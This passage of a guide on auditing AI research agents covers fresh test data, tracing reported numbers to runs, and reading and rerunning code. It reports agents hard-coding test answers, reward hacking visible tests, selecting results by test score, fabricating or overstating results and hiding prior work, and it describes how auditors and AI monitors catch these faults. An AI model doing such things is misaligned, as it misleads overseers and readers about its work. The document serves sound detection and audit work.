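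Bertran and colleagues tested research agents with a stricter version of the Ladder, which reports only whether a submission beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well as agents that saw full scores. With limits of 50 submissions and seven improvements, the guaranteed maximum error on the classification tasks, which had validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 items, was between 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the dataset and the stage of the search. For 1,000 items, the paper's general formula gives an error of up to 10.5 points by the seventh improvement. A small organisation should therefore use limited feedback to slow the leak of information from the validation set, but take the reported figure from the final set.

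The leak seems to be small in ordinary practice. Bertran and colleagues cite a study of more than one hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting to public leaderboards. In AIRA2, choosing the winner on the search set gave almost the same result as choosing it on the unused set. These results are reassuring for large test sets and improvements clearly larger than the noise, but less so when an agent reports a gain of two or three points on 1,000 items.

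### New items, new datasets and new tasks

Fresh data can test a narrow claim or a broad one, and the auditor has to choose data that match what the paper says.

| Fresh data | In the example | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|
| New items from the same source | 1,000 unseen messages from the same inbox | the variant beats the baseline on messages like these |
| A new dataset | messages from another organisation | the method improves message classifiers generally |
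| A newly invented task | symbol sequences sorted by an unpublished rule | the agent can succeed without having met the problem before |

A variant that fails on another organisation's messages may still be better on the original inbox. If the paper claims only an improvement on that inbox, the failure doesn't refute the claim.

When a result depends on choices in the analysis, checking it requires at least new items from the same source. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey and told them to reach opposite conclusions about vitamin D and depression. One found that each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower). The other found no association, but its interval, converted to the same units, runs from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher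 and includes the first agent's estimate, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Even so, each agent could defend the conclusion it had been told to reach. Further analysis of the same survey would only add more defensible models, whereas an analysis fixed in advance and run on new participants would test the association.

A model cannot have seen a newly invented task during training. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* uses sequences of coloured shapes, labelled according to a hidden rule such as whether they contain exactly three triangles. The rules and data were new, so no published solution existed. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah also flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, which limits the expected score of a classifier made without using those labels to 80% or 70%. A score clearly above that limit would mean that the agent had used the test labels.

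Neither of the two research agents tested looked at test data during training. But both systems had the best-of-many problem built into their design, because the component that chose which experiments to report could see test scores. It favoured experiments that did well on the test even when their training or validation results were weak.

### Agents that do well on visible tests and worse on hidden ones

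Askarbekuly and colleagues saw an agent memorise answers in a real product. The task was to use an imperfect speech transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a person had recited, and to divide the transcript by verse. They gave two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the evaluation data and let each improve a program for up to an hour or 30 experiments. Each agent had three runs. The score measured error, so lower was better.

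Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. Much of the difference came from memorised answers, since Codex's programs contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers and Claude's had none. The team then repeated the comparison with a hidden test set, which they told the agents about. They also stopped showing the agents the expected answers and isolated the runs from one another. Both the memorisation and the gap in visible scores disappeared. Because the team made all these changes at once, it's unclear which of them worked.

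On the hidden data, Codex did better than Claude at finding and dividing verses, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. Codex had memorised answers in the first study, but in the second it wrote the program that generalised better. Its low error on the visible data revealed neither the memorisation nor the quality of its underlying method, and only the hidden test could measure that quality.

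Hidden tests can also expose incomplete programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests checked them in combination. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised test inputs.

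*SpecBench* counts the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking (exploiting the measure of success), which goes too far because an agent may honestly try to build a database and fail to make its parts work together. The weaker models in the study had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of ability was part of the problem. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking spreads, states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to show reward hacking. Its monitor also checks for other signs, such as values copied from the visible tests into the code. A hidden test shows that the visible score was too high, but someone has to read the code to find out why.

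### Comparing agents with a method they have not seen

Evaluators can withhold a solution as well as data. In a study published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

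On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and at equal running time that figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement once the evaluators excluded the gains from its repeated training runs.

The write-ups overstated what the agents had done. They explained the new mechanisms at length, although these contributed little, and barely acknowledged existing work, even where the agents' reasoning showed they had relied on it. Few statements were directly false. A reader with only the write-up would have seen a new technique and a higher score, but the evaluators could compare them with a known improvement on the same task. This comparison covers one research problem and two agents, so it is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measure of how often agents exaggerate.

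### When the hidden test misleads

The task soon stopped being fresh, because newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper appeared before Owen and Bye had finished their report. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of the method and never mentioned SDPO, although it had searched the supplied code for the name. Keeping the agent offline doesn't prevent this kind of contamination, because the knowledge is already in the model.

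Bertran and colleagues point out that a model may have memorised parts of a public validation set, and that an agent may download a ready-trained model that was trained on it. They banned such downloads on some tasks, including ImageNet, a well-known image collection. A stronger defence is to collect the test data after the model's training ended. The auditor should record when training ended and when the data was collected, and check these dates again whenever the organisation switches to a newer model.

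Wrong labels can make a good result look bad or a bad one look good. In the first recitation study, two recordings had inconsistent labels, so submitting the official answers gave an error of 0.008 instead of zero. Two of Codex's runs had lower errors than the official answers, at 0.006 and 0.005. Both agents later flagged one label as probably wrong, and the team corrected it. Random mistakes in a hidden set mostly shrink real gains. With two categories and 5% of the labels wrong, a gain of 2.7 points would appear as about 2.4. Systematic mistakes are worse, since they can favour the classifier that repeats them. Before rejecting a result, an auditor can recheck the labels of the 100 or so messages that decide the comparison.

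A hidden set may also contain too few of the cases that matter. Only 4 of the 258 recordings in the recitation data were not recitations at all, and Codex's only loss on the hidden test came from failing to reject one of these. For rare categories, the auditor needs to collect extra examples and report them separately.

Finally, fresh data may be harder. Bertran and colleagues describe a study by Recht and others, who built new test sets for ImageNet and another image collection by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell noticeably, but improvements on the old tests largely carried over to the new ones, which suggests that overfitting was not the main cause. Someone looking only at one model's lower score could have mistaken the change in the data for gaming. In the classifier example, suppose the variant gets 76.7% on next month's messages. If the baseline gets 74% on the same messages,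 the variant has kept its 2.7-point gain, and its six-point drop reflects a change in the messages.

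## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

A test on fresh messages can show whether the variant beats the baseline, but a paper contains dozens of other numbers, and collecting new data for each is impractical. The easiest way to check a finished paper is to trace its numbers. The auditor finds the run behind each one, recomputes the value from the saved outputs and compares it with the printed value, without retraining anything. A good run log makes this possible but isn't enough by itself. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that such records show what a system ran, but not which evidence supports each claim.

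### One table cell, step by step

Suppose the paper's main table gives the winning variant's accuracy as 82.7%, and the caption describes the figures as means over three seeds. As in the hash-chain example, the three trained models got 827, 791 and 803 of the 1,000 test items right. The auditor can trace the cell in five steps:

1. Write down the whole claim, including what the number describes and how precisely the paper prints it. Here it is 82.7%, to one decimal place, for this variant's mean test accuracy over three seeds.
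2. Find the runs that match the description. Search the log by variant, test set and seed, not by the value.
3. Recompute the value from the rawest outputs available. Comparing the three files of predicted labels with the true labels gives 827, 791 and 803 correct answers. The mean is 807, or 80.7%.
4. Compare the two values at the printed precision. A printed 82.7% stands for anything from 82.65% to 82.75%, and 80.7% is well outside that range.
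5. Label the number, and note which files led to the label so that someone else can repeat the check.

This cell is mismatched. The 82.7% is a real score, but it comes from the first seed alone, and the gain over the baseline shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.7 when the score is computed as the caption describes. The 82.7% would have been supported if the caption had described only the first seed.

| Label | What the auditor finds | In the example |
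|---|---|---|
| Supported | the right runs give the printed value | the caption describes the first seed only |
| Mismatched | the right runs give a different value | the caption promises a mean, which is 80.7% |
| Fabricated | a complete log contains no run that could have produced the value | nobody ever trained this variant |
| Untraceable | the files needed to decide are missing | the agent deleted the predicted labels |

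An auditor can call a number fabricated only if the log is complete and the agent couldn't edit it. Otherwise the number is untraceable, because the agent may have failed to save the run. Untraceable numbers are common. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 repositories produced by research agents and excluded 92, usually because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. It treated these as unverifiable, not as inconsistent.

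### Searching for the value is not enough

Searching the agent's files for "82.7" can't replace the second step, because experiments produce so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried such a search, it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. They also shifted real numbers by seven units in the last printed digit, and 88% of these wrong values still matched something in the files.

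The program that they built therefore compares words as well as values. For a table cell, it takes the words in the row label, column header and caption. It then looks at the words around each matching value in the result files and computes

score = shared words / √(distinct words in either set × words in the claim).

If the cell's words are "variant", "test" and "accuracy", and a log entry has those three plus "seed", the score is 3 / √(4 × 3), or 0.87. A line with a running time of 82.7 seconds shares no words with the cell and scores zero. The program certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of up to ten nearby values, such as 82.5 and 82.9. Comparing nearby values guards against coincidental matches, but it also makes the program refuse numbers when the log has many similar results. With 40 variants of one classifier in the log, the program might well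 refuse to certify a correct 82.7%.

Most refusals are harmless. In the sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues kept for a final test, an estimated 57% of the uncertified numbers were traceable. The program and a language model that saw the same evidence agreed in accepting 52 of 129 numbers, and 51 of those were traceable. An auditor can pass such numbers quickly and spend more time on the other 77.

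Another way to find the right source is to have the writing agent identify it. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) requires the agent to attach a "recipe" to every number, a few lines of code that compute the unrounded value from the raw data. A program reruns the recipe and checks that the result rounds to the printed number. It rejects recipes that contain the printed value as a constant or read data files the agent created or changed during the writing session. For the table cell, the recipe would average the three accuracies and return 80.7, exposing the error.

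Nguyen and Bagci tested this on 300 randomly chosen numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers. People recomputed 122 of them by hand, including every number the recipe check had flagged, and found 16 errors.

| Check | Errors caught, of 16 | Correct numbers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Search for stored values | 3 | 8 |
| Rerun of the writer's recipe | 14 | 27 |
| Audit by a strong language model | 12 | 10 |
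| Recipe or model audit | 16 | 31 |

Searching did badly because agents often compute new results that no file contains yet. The errors were mostly small, such as a change of −3.05% printed as −3.0%. In both errors that the recipes missed, the recipe computed a slightly different quantity from the one in the sentence. One recipe counted 14 data series, but two were variants of others, so the right count was 12. A recipe proves only that some computation gives the number, so the auditor still has to compare that computation with the text.

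### What audits of finished papers have found

*FabScore*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, is the largest audit and covers 6,978 claims from 144 AI-written papers. A coding agent listed the reported results and figures in each paper, compared them with the code and logs, and ran the code when reading wasn't enough to check a claim. It then gave each claim one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
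|---|---|---|
| Verified | the code, the logs or a new run support the claim | 50.0% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence (two verdicts) | the agent can't decide | 28.8% |
| Data fabrication | the code uses different data from the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | the code follows a different procedure | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | the outputs give a different value | 3.0% |

If a claim has several problems, the agent records the earliest one in the order data, experiment, result. "Fabrication" here covers any mismatch, whether or not the agent invented anything. In 86% of the result fabrications, the printed value conflicted with the stored logs. For example, one paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but its results file had 2.2. Tracing numbers to outputs would catch such cases with little effort. It would miss much of the larger category of experiment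 fabrication, because the paper's numbers can exactly match the output of the wrong experiment.

The headline precision of 98.6% comes from 30 of these papers. Pairs of human experts reviewed the 144 fabrications that FabScore had detected with Claude Code and confirmed 142. They didn't look for fabrications that it had missed, but when FabScore used OpenAI's Codex as the coding agent, it detected 337 fabrications in the same papers, and the experts confirmed 270. If both agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, Claude Code found at most 53% of the fabrications. A paper may therefore contain fabrications even if FabScore detects none with Claude Code.

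Reading a paper is a poor substitute for tracing its numbers to the runs that produced them. AI reviewers at the Agents4Science conference raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabrications that FabScore found in the submissions. Even when reviewers notice a wrong number, it may have little effect on their verdict. Nguyen and Bagci planted five wrong numbers in each of 60 papers. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of them, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

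Fabrication rates range from 0.4% of claims in the papers by FARS to more than half in those by MLR-Agent, an older and simpler research agent. In the FabScore audit by Chen and colleagues, simulated or hard-coded values replaced part of the experiment in about 45% of the experiment fabrications, or 7.5% of all claims. Hard-coding was much rarer in *Into the Unknown*, where an AI judge graded each of the 135 submissions four times. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed all 540 judgments criterion by criterion. The judge found mismatches between code and paper in 52% of its checks for them, mismatches between numbers and recorded evidence in 38%, and hard-coded values in 1%. *Into the Unknown* used newer agents than most of the papers in the FabScore audit, which may explain part of the difference.

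An auditor who checks only the main results can overestimate how traceable a paper's numbers are. The judge in *Into the Unknown* applied about 2.4 traceability criteria per submission and rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 almost as highly as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program, which checks numbers throughout a paper, certified 63% of Sol's numbers but 14% of Opus's. Opus may report its main results more carefully than its other numbers, but nobody has yet labelled enough of them by hand to be sure.

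Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five research agents, including their own, also called ScientistOne. They required every claim to have a "chain of evidence" leading back to a source. To check a paper's score, they reran its code with the benchmark's official scoring program and accepted a difference of up to 1%, or more if repeated scores varied widely. They excluded the 15 papers on one task because its scores depend on the hardware. Of the other 60 papers, 42 passed, including all 12 by ScientistOne and 5 to 11 of the 12 by each other agent.

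In one failure, an agent reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark that runs from zero to one. It had computed a different measure, a sum of squared lengths, and presented it as the benchmark score. The paper was internally consistent and compared the method with a baseline, which scored 1,537,927.99. Because the agent had calculated the number, a search for the digits could well have found them, but anyone who knows the benchmark's scale can reject the score. When Meng and colleagues ran the submitted code, it crashed.

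Other failures were easier to overlook. AI Scientist-v2, a research agent from the company Sakana AI, failed on 7 of 12 papers, and in four of those the reported score came from a different run than that of the submitted code. In one case the submitted code scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from a side experiment that had altered one component. Another of the four papers understated its result, so the agent wasn't always picking the better number. Five programs by another agent crashed because helper files were missing from the submission, so not every failure involved a false number.

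### Gates that refuse a number without a source

An organisation can audit any finished paper whose files survive, including one from another organisation. If it runs its own agents, it can also check each number during writing and block any that lacks a valid source.

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system with two gates. Before a run, the agent has to state which files and metrics will prove success. Afterwards, a program checks that the run exists in a tracking database, that it finished and that the files are there. Chen compared this system with an agent that had only instructions to review its own work. That agent claimed success on all eight test tasks, but none of the claims passed verification. With both gates, seven tasks passed and one never started, while total running time rose from 24 to 26 minutes.

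These results are weaker than they look. Logging was optional for the agent without gates, so the zero shows that evidence was missing, not that the agent did no work. A version with only the second gate had a reported "hallucination" rate of 25%, but the gate had blocked both claims behind that figure. The first gate also stopped a task that had passed without it. The second gate checks at most that a metric is within a permitted range, so a run that scored 79.1% could pass even if the paper printed 82.7%.

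ScientistOne links each number in a paper to a specific line of the experiment log as it writes the paper. A program then found that 627 of the 639 numbers in its papers matched the linked lines, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms. But the program allows a relative difference of 5%, which is too loose to verify small improvements. For example, it would accept the baseline's 80.0% as a match for 82.7%.

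The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes a stricter check in DREAMS, an agent that runs materials simulations. For every number it reports, DREAMS must cite the identifier of a stored tool result, and the value must match. Only a tool call can create such a result. A supervising agent also names in advance which results the report must include, so that the writer can't leave out an inconvenient one. A language model then judges whether each source makes sense. On 62 legitimate cases and 83 convincing fakes, the most balanced of the five models tested missed 3 fakes and flagged 1 legitimate case. The strictest missed 1 fake and flagged 10 legitimate cases. The developers tuned the judge on these cases, so its error rates on new ones may be higher. In one run, the judge used about 10% of all tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

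To compare gates and audits, Nguyen and Bagci planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and asked Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 to revise the papers, with the recipe check built in at different points.

| When the check runs | Errors left per paper | Writer's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| When the agent chooses to call it | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| After each edit, as a message | 0 | 8.7 |
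| Before each edit, refusing failures | 0 | 19.9 |
| The recipe fills in the number | 0 | 7.8 |
| Instead, a model audits the finished paper | 0.12 | 14.0, plus 18.6 for the auditor |

The check has to run automatically, but refusing edits worked no better than sending a message and took more than twice as many turns. Messages worked even when the lead author had forbidden weakening the headline results. However, all the planted errors were in numbers that already had correct recipes, which is the easiest case for this method. The requirement also led the agent to add fewer new numbers, 10 to 13 per paper compared with about 31 without the check. That may remove clutter, but it may also remove results that readers need, which is a good reason to copy DREAMS's list of required results.

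For an organisation's own agents, it seems best to have recipes fill in the numbers and to audit a sample for meaning. The recipes prevent copying errors with almost no extra effort. For most of the papers tested, rerunning all of a paper's recipes took about a second or less.

### What a perfect trace leaves open

A correctly copied number can still come from a flawed experiment. Every step of the trace would succeed even if the test messages had been in the training data, or if the 82.7% were the best of 40 scores.

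The run itself may also be fake. Chen and colleagues describe a paper that reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of attempts that reached a goal. The scoring script added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85 without counting any attempts. An auditor who compared the paper only with the script's output would have found nothing wrong.

In Meng and colleagues' audit, three research agents independently found the same flaw in a benchmark about arranging tables so that a language model can reuse more of the text it has already processed. Their programs moved values into the wrong columns, which raised the score but ruined the table. The official scoring program counted rows and characters and didn't detect the error. One of the resulting scores, 0.697, was reproducible and passed the score check. Five AI judges also read each program for rule-breaking, with a majority needed to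 record a violation. Two judges flagged the program behind the 0.697 and only one flagged ScientistOne's program, so neither counted as a violation.

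## Reading the code and the logs

An auditor can trace a printed number back to the program that produced it, but sometimes the fault is in the program, as with the success rate built on a fixed 0.85 and the tables with values in the wrong columns. To find such faults, the auditor has to read the code and logs and compare them with the paper and the assignment.

### What to look for

Research code is often too long to read in full, so it helps to start with four questions.

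| Question | Where to look | Warning sign in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the code open the test data? | every line that loads the test file, and what happens to the data afterwards | training stops when the test score peaks |
| How many runs were there, and which one is in the paper? | the run log, and loops inside scripts | 40 runs in the log, one in the paper |
| Do the metric and dataset match the assignment? | the scoring function itself, not its name | "accuracy" skips messages that the classifier is unsure about |
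| Did the agent shrink or replace the data? | row counts, random generators, and what the code does if a file fails to load | the program tests on the first 200 messages |

The question about test data needs the most care, because test messages can influence a classifier even when they aren't among its training examples. For instance, the agent may choose the classifier's vocabulary from all the messages, including the test set. A search for the file name finds only the line that loads the data, so the auditor has to follow the data through the rest of the program.

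Reading the code before the paper may also help, since a confident description makes it easy to assume the code matches it. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that conferences give reviewers a summary generated from the executed code. Authors could correct their code or reply to the reviewers, but they couldn't edit the summary.

### What two research agents did

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested two research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, for four pitfalls: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data, misusing metrics, and selecting results by their test scores. All the tests used the task with the coloured shapes and the hidden rule.

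In the benchmark test, each agent had to choose four of 20 datasets. The datasets had random names and ranged from easy to very hard, and the agents could see a best known score for each. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty. It took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the 945 runs where it made a choice, and the researchers reshuffled the list every time. AI Scientist-v2 preferred easy datasets. Datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels made up 47% of its choices when it could see the best known scores, but only 18% when it couldn't.

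In the leakage test, the flipped labels limited the score an agent could get honestly to about 80% or 70%. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit in one of 20 runs, scoring 71% against a limit of 70% after testing on only part of the data. AI Scientist-v2 exceeded it in five of 20 runs, scoring 100% in three of them. These scores came from testing on a subset or on invented sequences, not from leaked answers. An auditor who knew the limit could tell from the paper that something was wrong, but would need the code to find out what. In another run, Agent Laboratory also used invented data but scored only 66%, so the result didn't look suspicious. The explanation for using invented data, faster training or prototyping, was in the log.

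For the metric test, the researchers defined two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. They then added label errors that lowered one measure more than the other. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the instructions listed first. When the shape measure came first, the agent reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it gave the lower score. AI Scientist-v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and substituted others, such as its training loss.

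The most serious fault was that the component choosing which experiments to report had access to their test scores. To measure the effect, the researchers gave it five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. If the component did not use test scores, its choices would have stayed the same. AI Scientist-v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores in none of 200 trials before the reversal and in 98 of 200 after it. For Agent Laboratory, the number rose from 2 to 20.

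### A language model as auditor

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah then tested whether a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. The model got the task description, a short list of rules, and either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. It had to answer yes or no and cite evidence.

| Pitfall | Paper alone: accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | With logs and code: accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
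|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 51.4% | 47% | 44% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the model's accuracy was 51%, close to chance. Adding the logs and code raised it to 74%. The study reports p-values below one in ten million for all four improvements, but the accuracies in its table imply about 0.002 for easy benchmarks and 0.001 for selection by test score. Those two improvements are still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the study suggests.

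The detection rates probably don't apply to ordinary audits. Because the agents rarely or never leaked data or misused metrics, the researchers planted these faults in existing projects. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and altered the logs to match. A vocabulary built from all the messages, including those in the test set, would be much harder to notice. On the other hand, the published instructions for detecting selection by test score end with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently a copying error. If the model received that wording, its 67% may be too low. Newer models may also do better than this one, which dates from 2025.

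### How often a flag is right

Half of the projects in this test had the fault, but in practice the share may be much lower. Suppose one paper in ten leaks test data, and the model audits 1,000 papers with their logs and code. It would flag 83 of the 100 papers with leaks and 198 (22%) of the 900 without. Only 83 of its 281 flags, or about 30%, would be right.

This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a fault once a check has flagged a paper:

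share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of papers with the fault, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With d at 83% and f at 22%, the results are:

| Papers that leak | Flags that are right | Unflagged papers that leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 18% |
| 10% | 30% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 17% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 4% | 0.2% |

The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of a leak by d/f, here 83/22, or about 3.8. If one paper in ten leaks, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to about 3.8:9. With the paper alone, the multiplier is 47/56, or 0.84, so a flag would slightly lower the odds of a leak. This is probably noise around a multiplier of one, which would mean the flag carries no information.

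When faults are uncommon, reducing false alarms helps more than detecting more faults. If the model caught every leak but kept its false-alarm rate of 22%, the share of correct flags would rise only from 30% to 34%. For 80% of its flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 2%.

Using a second auditor and acting only on papers that both flag would reduce false flags. If the auditors' mistakes were unrelated, 61% of these joint flags would be right, although the pair would catch only 69% of the leaks. Two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so pairing them would help less.

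Although only about 30% of the flags are correct, they are useful for deciding which papers to examine. The 281 flagged papers include 83 of the 100 leaks, whereas 281 papers chosen at random would include about 28. If the model cites the file and line behind each flag, a person can often dismiss a false alarm quickly.

### Steps that the paper leaves out

The model in that test had to look for one named fault at a time. Models miss more when they have to find any important mismatch between a paper and its code. For *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 such mismatches in published research, using complaints on the code-sharing site GitHub and reports by people who had tried to reproduce the work. The best of 22 models found 46.7% of them.

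Most of the mismatches the models did report were real. In a closer check of 20 papers, 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports and 88% of GPT-5's were correct. These rates were high partly because the papers had 129 known mismatches, more than six each, and by Bayes' rule a report is more likely to be correct when mismatches are common. Gemini found 41% of the 129 and GPT-5 found 51%, so an empty list from either model is weak evidence that the code matches the paper.

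Models had most trouble with steps in the code that the paper doesn't mention. If a paper describes a step, the auditor can look for it in the code. But code contains many details that no paper would include, and the auditor has to judge which matter. This is a serious weakness when auditing research agents, because an undisclosed subsample is this kind of omission. Detection also fell as the paper and code got longer.

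*Dude* (2026) describes a system that searches a paper's code for what the paper describes, then for important steps that the first search didn't cover. A filter removes details that have little to do with the paper's contribution. For example, code that stores a model's numbers in 8 bits matters in a paper about compressing models, but hardly at all in one about a new design for classifiers.

Confirming a finding can take a lot of work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One scientist reported that the code "fully confirms the data leakage claim" made in a review. Another thought a reviewer was probably right that a check was missing, but hadn't read all the code and couldn't rule out that the check was elsewhere.

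### Turning a criticism into a test

Even a correct criticism may not change the result. Suppose an auditor of the text classifier finds near copies of 60 test messages in the training data, and the winning variant labelled all 60 correctly. Without those messages, the variant gets 767 of 940 right, or 81.6%. If the baseline also got all 60 right, its score drops to 740 of 940, and the variant's gain is 2.9 points, slightly more than before. If the baseline got only 40 of them right, its score is 760 of 940, and the gain shrinks to 0.7 points. The auditor can find the copies by reading the code, but needs to rescore the saved labels to tell which case applies, which a short script can do in seconds.

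A large experiment with AI referees compared reading such scripts with running them. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues published *A Society of AI Scientists* in November 2026. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing 936 studies, with code and data. In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with AI referees, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each.

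The referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If the repeated objections count as false alarms, the detection rate is 69% and the false-alarm rate is 63%, so an objection multiplies the odds of a flaw by only 1.1. Counting them this way is slightly harsh on the referees, because a disclosed weakness can still deserve criticism.

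The editor did better by reading code. While the referees were offline because they had run out of credit, the editor examined three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant. These cases are too few to give a detection rate, but a referee reading only the text would have had little chance of finding the faults.

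A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. The scripts overturned the main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had rated major, and for 24 of the 120 they had rated minor. The referees' ratings were therefore informative but unreliable. An editor who tested only the criticisms rated major would have missed 24 of the 101 that overturned a conclusion. The scripts need checking too, since a script can contain a bug or test something slightly different from the original criticism.

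Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, makes a stronger case for running the calculations. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 read 111 published physics papers and tried to reproduce their calculations. It raised 88 substantive concerns, 85 of which came only after it had run a calculation. One of the three it raised while reading was about an energy at least a thousand times larger than is physically plausible. Huang concludes that criticism comes from reproduction and not from reading, but the agent's instructions were only to reproduce the papers, not to criticise them.

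When Huang told another agent to list its concerns about a single paper before using any tools, it listed 14. One was that the paper had underestimated a material's band gap, an electronic property that affects how a transistor switches. The agent was right about that, but it wrongly expected a larger gap to make the transistor switch off more sharply. The recalculated gap was 69% larger, and the transistor switched off slightly less sharply, while its current when switched on changed by only 4%.

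Running code can't replace reading, because someone first has to suspect a problem and decide what to test. Some errors are also in the interpretation. Maier reports that agents in the 936-study experiment once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors (refusals from a service that has received too many requests) as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Plotting the data again would have produced the same collapse, but reading the error messages would have revealed the cause. Similarly, rerunning the program that overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer would have produced the same score.

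## Rerunning the supplied code from scratch

An auditor has to run the code, not just read it, to find out whether it works and gives the reported 82.7%. In the audit by Meng and colleagues, some of the submitted programs crashed, and others gave a different score from the paper's. Rerunning code is mostly mechanical, but files left over from the original experiment can let a rerun succeed without computing anything, so preparing for the rerun is as important as doing it.

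### The procedure

For the text classifier, a full rerun has eight steps:

1. Write down which numbers to check, how many times to run the code, and how to calculate the tolerance (the largest difference from the reported value that still counts as a match).
2. Start a new machine or container from the environment snapshot, with nothing from the agent's workspace on it.
3. Copy in the code and the raw data from their snapshots, and check the hashes.
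4. Delete everything that the code should produce itself, such as processed data, trained models, predicted labels, result tables and outputs saved in notebooks.
5. Keep the paper and its numbers off the machine, and cut network access after installing the software.
6. Run the unchanged code with the original seed, from the raw messages to the final table. If the code needs a repair, record the repair next to the result.
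7. Run the variant and the baseline again with new seeds.
8. Compare the results with the paper on a different machine.

At 15 minutes per run, ten new seeds for each of the two classifiers take five hours of GPU time.

Starting a rerun from the raw data makes a large difference. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 psychology articles. The teams found 58.2% of the articles fully reproducible when they started from the original researchers' final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. The difficulty was in reconstructing the earlier steps, such as cleaning the data and excluding participants. In the classifier example, if the agent had deleted the hardest messages during cleaning, a rerun that began with the cleaned messages would not reveal it.

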